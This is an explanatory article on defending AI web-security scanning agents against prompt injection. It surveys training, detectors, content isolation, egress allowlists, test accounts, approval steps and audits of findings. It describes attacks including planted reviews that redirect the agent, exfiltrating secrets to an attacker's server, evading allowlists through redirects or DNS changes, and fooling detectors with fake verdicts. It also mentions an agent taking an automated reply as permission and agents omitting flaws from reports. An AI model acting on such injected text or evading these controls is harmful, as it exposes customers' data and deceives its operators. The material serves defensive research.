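OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to put a user's instructions ahead of a tool's text, but the 92.5% success rate shows that this training did little against a persistent attacker. PIPETTE helped much more, though 4 successes in 40 could mean a true rate anywhere from roughly 3% to 24%. The tasks were also harder than usual to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

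These results suggest that repeated attempts on the same task are far from independent. Fixed attacks succeeded against the PIPETTE-trained GPT-OSS-20B in 2.24% of attempts on average. If 248 independent attempts each had that chance, at least one would succeed on 99.6% of tasks, but the search succeeded on only 10%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks and sets of tasks, but it suggests that a model that resists one injection on a task tends to resist many variants of it.

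Training can reduce every kind of redirection, and one training method, PIPETTE, had little effect on ordinary work. When there was no attack, the task completion rate rose slightly for two models and fell by about one percentage point for two others. Earlier methods could lower it far more; one cut Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 40% to 15%.

None of these tests involved a security scan. The check on whether an action serves the user's goal may work less well in a scan, because almost any test request can seem to serve an order to find flaws. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of ten defences, found that attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague. The bookshop's owner should therefore name the permitted hosts and actions instead of telling the agent to "test the shop".

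The scanner's operator probably can't retrain a commercial model, but can ask its developer how many distinct attack techniques the training covered and how the agent performed against an attacker with hundreds of attempts. Help Net Security considers both answers more informative than a count of successful attacks.

### Detecting injected text

A detector checks text for signs of injection, and the harness can withhold a flagged page or stop the scan. In principle, this prevents any redirection that starts with recognisable instructions.

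*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors, six for text and six for images, on attacks against web agents. The best single text detector, PromptArmor, asks GPT-4o whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. It caught 27.7% of 991 malicious passages. Flagging a passage if any of five detectors flagged it raised the figure to only 30.8%.

PromptArmor caught 96% of the explicit instructions in one set of web pages and 61% of those in forum posts and bug reports, but none of the passages without an explicit instruction. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the posts and bug reports to remove explicit instructions but keep the attacker's intent, its detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The 70% differs from the 61% in the main results, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

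The stranger's note about shared invoices is a false statement rather than a command, so a detector trained to look for commands would probably miss it.

False alarms accumulate in the same way as attacks. The combined detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and bug reports. With an average of 6.717 passages on a page, and assuming independence, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is

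1 − (1 − 0.0248)⁶·⁷¹⁷ ≈ 0.155

or 15.5%. If the harness skipped every flagged page, the scan would leave many harmless pages untested. An intruder could exploit this by planting an obvious injection on the page whose flaw he wanted to protect. The harness should therefore list flagged pages as untested and send them to a person or a more restricted reader.

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector specifically for web agents. WARD reads a page's text, its screenshot and the user's task while the agent works. Its training set contained 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms. Both sizes of the model caught every attack on four outside benchmarks.

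Injected text can also mislead a detector that uses a language model. Cao and colleagues added text that imitated the detector's own verdict that a page was harmless. Before they trained the larger WARD model on such attacks, its detection rate fell as low as 17% in one test. After the training, both WARD models caught all the attacks, although the training had not included the exact texts used in the test.

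Another test of WARD let an attacker rewrite each injection up to ten times. The attacker got past the smaller model on 5.62% of samples and the larger on 3.12%. The websites were new to WARD, but the attack system had been used to train it. A different attack system succeeded on about 3% of 1,700 samples from general text tasks, so WARD's resistance does not depend entirely on familiarity with the attacker.

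WARD raised false alarms on 0.20% to 0.35% of steps in ordinary browsing tasks. At 0.25% per step, a 500-step scan would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming steps are independent. WARD took about 2.4 seconds or less per step, less than the agents took, so it could run in parallel with them without slowing them down. Its developers acknowledge that it may miss attacks hidden in tiny changes to an image. They did not test it on a security scan, where suspicious strings are a normal part of the work and an injection may arrive in a response header that WARD does not receive.

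Detection results also depend heavily on the test. PromptArmor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless passages in Liu and colleagues' study. In Cao and colleagues' pop-up test, it wrongly flagged about 88% of harmless pages, a rate implied by the accuracy figures they report.

A defense that blocks fixed attacks can still fail when the attacker adapts. *AutoDojo* reports that one detector, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 28% of cases. CAI's guardrails achieved their perfect score against known attacks, so they may also do worse against adaptive ones.

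### Isolating untrusted content

A designer can keep a page's text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. In a system called CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's task alone. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted pages and extracts the data the plan needs. Instructions injected into a page therefore cannot add a tool call to the plan.

In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded in 1.7% of runs with CaMeL and 33.3% without it. But under attack, the agent completed the user's task in 37% of runs with CaMeL, 44% without a defence and 58% with PIPETTE.

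A fixed plan could be a greater drawback for a scanning agent than for other agents, because a scanning agent is useful largely for choosing its next test from what it has just read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, notes that real agents often have to rely on what they observe while working. A scanning agent that couldn't do this would lose much of its advantage over a conventional scanner.

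As a compromise, the bookshop's owner could have the reading model answer a short list of questions about each page, such as whether it is an invoice and whether the name on it matches the logged-in account. The planning model would see only those answers. They would have to exclude free text, which could carry the stranger's instruction to the planning model. The scan would miss anything that no question covered, such as a password left in the page's source code. The reading model might also answer falsely, so the report could still be wrong.

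When the agent scans a copy of the site, the owner could first replace the customers' reviews with text written by his staff. This removes the stranger's note with almost no effort, although the copy might then lack the unusual input that would expose a flaw in the review page. Replacing the reviews offers no protection when the agent scans a site that someone else controls.

### Egress control

Egress control limits which hosts the agent can contact, regardless of the model's output. The simplest form is an allowlist, enforced by code outside the model that blocks every other destination.

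Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared this with defences written into the prompt. They asked an agent to summarise a web page while the agent's context contained a secret, such as an access key. Planted text contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks its reply to the user looked normal. It did not contact the server in any of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

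The researchers then tried each defence in 30 runs of one version of the attack.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 20 |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 30 |
| Instruction and labels together | 17 |
| Allowlist of domains | 0 |
| Checks for suspicious addresses | 0 |

The injected prompt led the agent to try to send the data in all 30 runs, but the code enforcing the allowlist blocked every request.

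The experiment used one small model from the Qwen2.5 family with minimal instructions, so the rates for the prompt defences may not apply to newer agents. The allowlist's perfect score is unsurprising, because the attacker's domain was not on the list. Lan and colleagues call the last defence in the table "redirect detection", but in this test it blocked bare numerical addresses, certain domain endings and suspicious words in the address, including "collect". An attacker could avoid the word filter by choosing another word.

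Filters that looked for secrets in outgoing requests also stopped the attack in tests, but an attacker can split a secret into short pieces that look harmless separately. Such filters could also interfere with legitimate scans. A scanner often has to send words like "password" in its tests, and a filter for random-looking strings could block the ones that validators rely on.

For the bookshop, an allowlist containing only the copy would have blocked the request to the stockroom printer and the message to the stranger's contact form. It would also have prevented the agent from looking up documentation or downloading a tool during the scan, so the owner would have had to provide these beforehand.

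#### Why the final destination matters

An allowlist can fail if it checks only the address in the agent's original request. Suppose an allowed site has an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link specifies. The agent requests that page, the allowlist approves the request, and the page redirects to a site that isn't on the list. The harness's browser follows the redirect automatically and sends along any data in the link. The harness must therefore check each redirect's destination before following it.

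The harness also has to check the IP address behind a domain name, because whoever controls the domain can change its records to point to a machine on the scanner's internal network. The harness should look up the address, check it, and connect to that same address without looking it up again.

An approved server can still forward a request to another destination. In PortSwigger's routing attack, the scanner connects to the site's front-end server, which then forwards the request. A rule on the scanner's machine can check only the first connection, which is permitted. The harness can prevent the attack by setting the header that names the destination instead of letting the agent set it, but then the agent cannot test for the routing flaw.

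The same problem arises with server-side request forgery, because the vulnerable server makes the onward request. The owner can test for both flaws if he puts the copy on a network with no route to the real printer and restricts the copy's outgoing connections as well as the scanner's.

Lan and colleagues add that attackers can send data through a legitimate site they have broken into or an abandoned subdomain they have taken over. A short list of exact host names leaves fewer such routes than a rule that approves a whole domain.

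Even an egress rule that blocks every other host has to let the agent use the site it is testing. A redirected agent could still delete every book in the copy, post a customer's details in a public review on the live shop, or leave the invoice flaw out of its report.

### Accounts and machines with little to lose

PortSwigger advises designers to assume that an attacker can take over a scanner's reasoning, and to limit the scanner's permissions. The scanner should have dedicated test accounts with only the permissions needed for the current test. The website itself should enforce those limits. The scanner should also treat any text that users can change as a possible injection.

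The bookshop's agent needs only two dummy customer accounts for the invoice test. If it is never given a staff password, a planted review cannot make it use one.

An agent without a staff account cannot log in to the staff area and look for flaws there, so its scan covers less of the site. The owner can scan that area separately, using a staff account on a copy of the site that contains no real customer data, and should remove that account's access when the scan ends.

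Limits on the agent's account fail if the agent finds a flaw that gives it more access, which is another reason to test on a copy of the site that the owner can restore.

To protect the computer that runs the agent, the harness starts each scan on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer, and deletes it afterwards. The virtual machine has no personal files, and the harness keeps the key for the language model elsewhere. If a page causes the agent to run a hostile program, the program can steal little and is deleted with the machine.

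Deleting the machine also removes anything planted in the agent's memory, which might otherwise redirect later scans. But it removes useful notes about the site too, so the agent has to repeat some of its exploration. During the scan, the harness must copy the logs to another machine, where a hostile program cannot alter them.

Running the scanner on a disposable machine does not protect the website being scanned. Lan and colleagues point out that ordinary isolation does little when the agent's task requires web requests, because a harmful request uses the same permitted tool as a legitimate one. A hostile program could also attack other machines before the scan ends, so the disposable machine still needs limits on its outbound traffic.

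### Approval of changes

An approval step pauses the scan before an action that would change something, such as deleting an account or posting a review. The harness shows the request to a person and sends it only if the person agrees. This can stop a harmful change that an allowlist would permit because it is within the scan's scope.

The harness needs a way to recognise these actions. A list of sensitive pages and functions, written by hand by the owner, would work better than pausing before every POST request. Many search forms use POST without changing anything, and some badly built sites delete items in response to a GET request. The list takes time to write, however, and may leave gaps.

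The person approving a request also needs a reliable description of it. If the agent writes that description, a planted review can influence it, so ordinary code should display the exact destination, account and data instead. The approval should come through a separate control in the harness that the agent cannot operate. In AISI's tests, Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission, and a harness that waited for a real approval would have prevented that mistake.

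Suppose a scan makes 2,000 requests, 200 of which would change something. If the owner takes 30 seconds to consider each of those 200, he would spend 100 minutes reviewing them and would probably read the later ones less carefully. Asking him about every request would be far worse. Lan and colleagues argue that doing so would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that users often can't judge whether a request presented as a routine connection check is legitimate.

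Approving the agent's requests is most useful on the live shop, where a mistake could affect customers. On the copy, the owner can let the agent change anything and restore a saved version afterwards. Approving requests does not protect him from a false report in either case.

### Independent checks of findings and coverage

Validators check only the findings that an agent submits, so to catch an omission the owner needs a record that the agent cannot rewrite.

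The harness can save each suspected flaw as soon as it appears in the agent's output. The agent may later add a reason for dismissing the flaw, but it cannot delete the entry. If the stranger's note leads the agent to conclude that shared invoices are intended, the owner still sees the entry and can reject the explanation. Validators can also test dismissed entries. Keeping them makes the report longer and adds false alarms.

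That record does not help if the agent never examined the invoices. The owner can compare the harness's request log with a list of the shop's pages from a conventional crawler or the source code. The comparison should also cover which accounts the agent used and which tests it ran, because opening an invoice does not show that the agent tried to open someone else's. Skipped pages then appear as untested, so the owner does not mistake an empty report for a clean result.

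Another check is to plant known flaws in the copy without telling the agent. Suppose the agent normally finds each of three planted flaws with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all three in an ordinary scan is

(1 − 0.8)³ = 0.008

or 0.8%, so missing all of them would be a strong sign that something had gone wrong. Finding them all would be weaker evidence that the scan was sound, since the stranger's note might suppress only the invoice flaw.

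A second scan with a different model can expose other omissions, especially if the owner first removes text written by strangers from the copy, because a note that misleads one agent may also mislead the other. Ordinary code can also set a minimum severity for certain flaws. For instance, it could rate any confirmed access to another customer's data as at least "high", whatever the agent has written.

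These checks happen too late to prevent a harmful request, and they take more preparation than the scan itself. A flaw can still go undetected if neither the agent nor the owner's tests check for it.

### Defences by type of redirection

The following table matches each defence to changed targets, actions and reports.

| Defence | Changed targets | Changed actions | Changed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
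| Resistance training | Makes them less likely | Makes them less likely | May reduce them, but tests focused on injected tasks |
| Injection detection | Catches some explicit instructions | Catches some explicit instructions | Often misses false statements |
| Isolation of untrusted content | Stops page text from adding targets to the plan | Stops unplanned tool calls | Allows false answers from the reading model |
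| Egress control | Blocks hosts outside the scope if it checks the final destination | Blocks disclosure to outside hosts, but not damage inside the scope | No protection |
| Least-privilege test accounts | Close some restricted pages | Limit changes unless the agent gains more access | No protection |
| Disposable machine | No protection by itself | Protects the operator's files and removes hostile programs afterwards | Stops planted memories from affecting later scans |
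| Approval of changes | Stops only those requests that a person reviews and rejects | Stops harmful changes that a person recognises | No protection |
| Independent checks | Reveal stray requests and skipped pages afterwards | Reveal recorded changes afterwards | Reject invented findings and expose some omissions |
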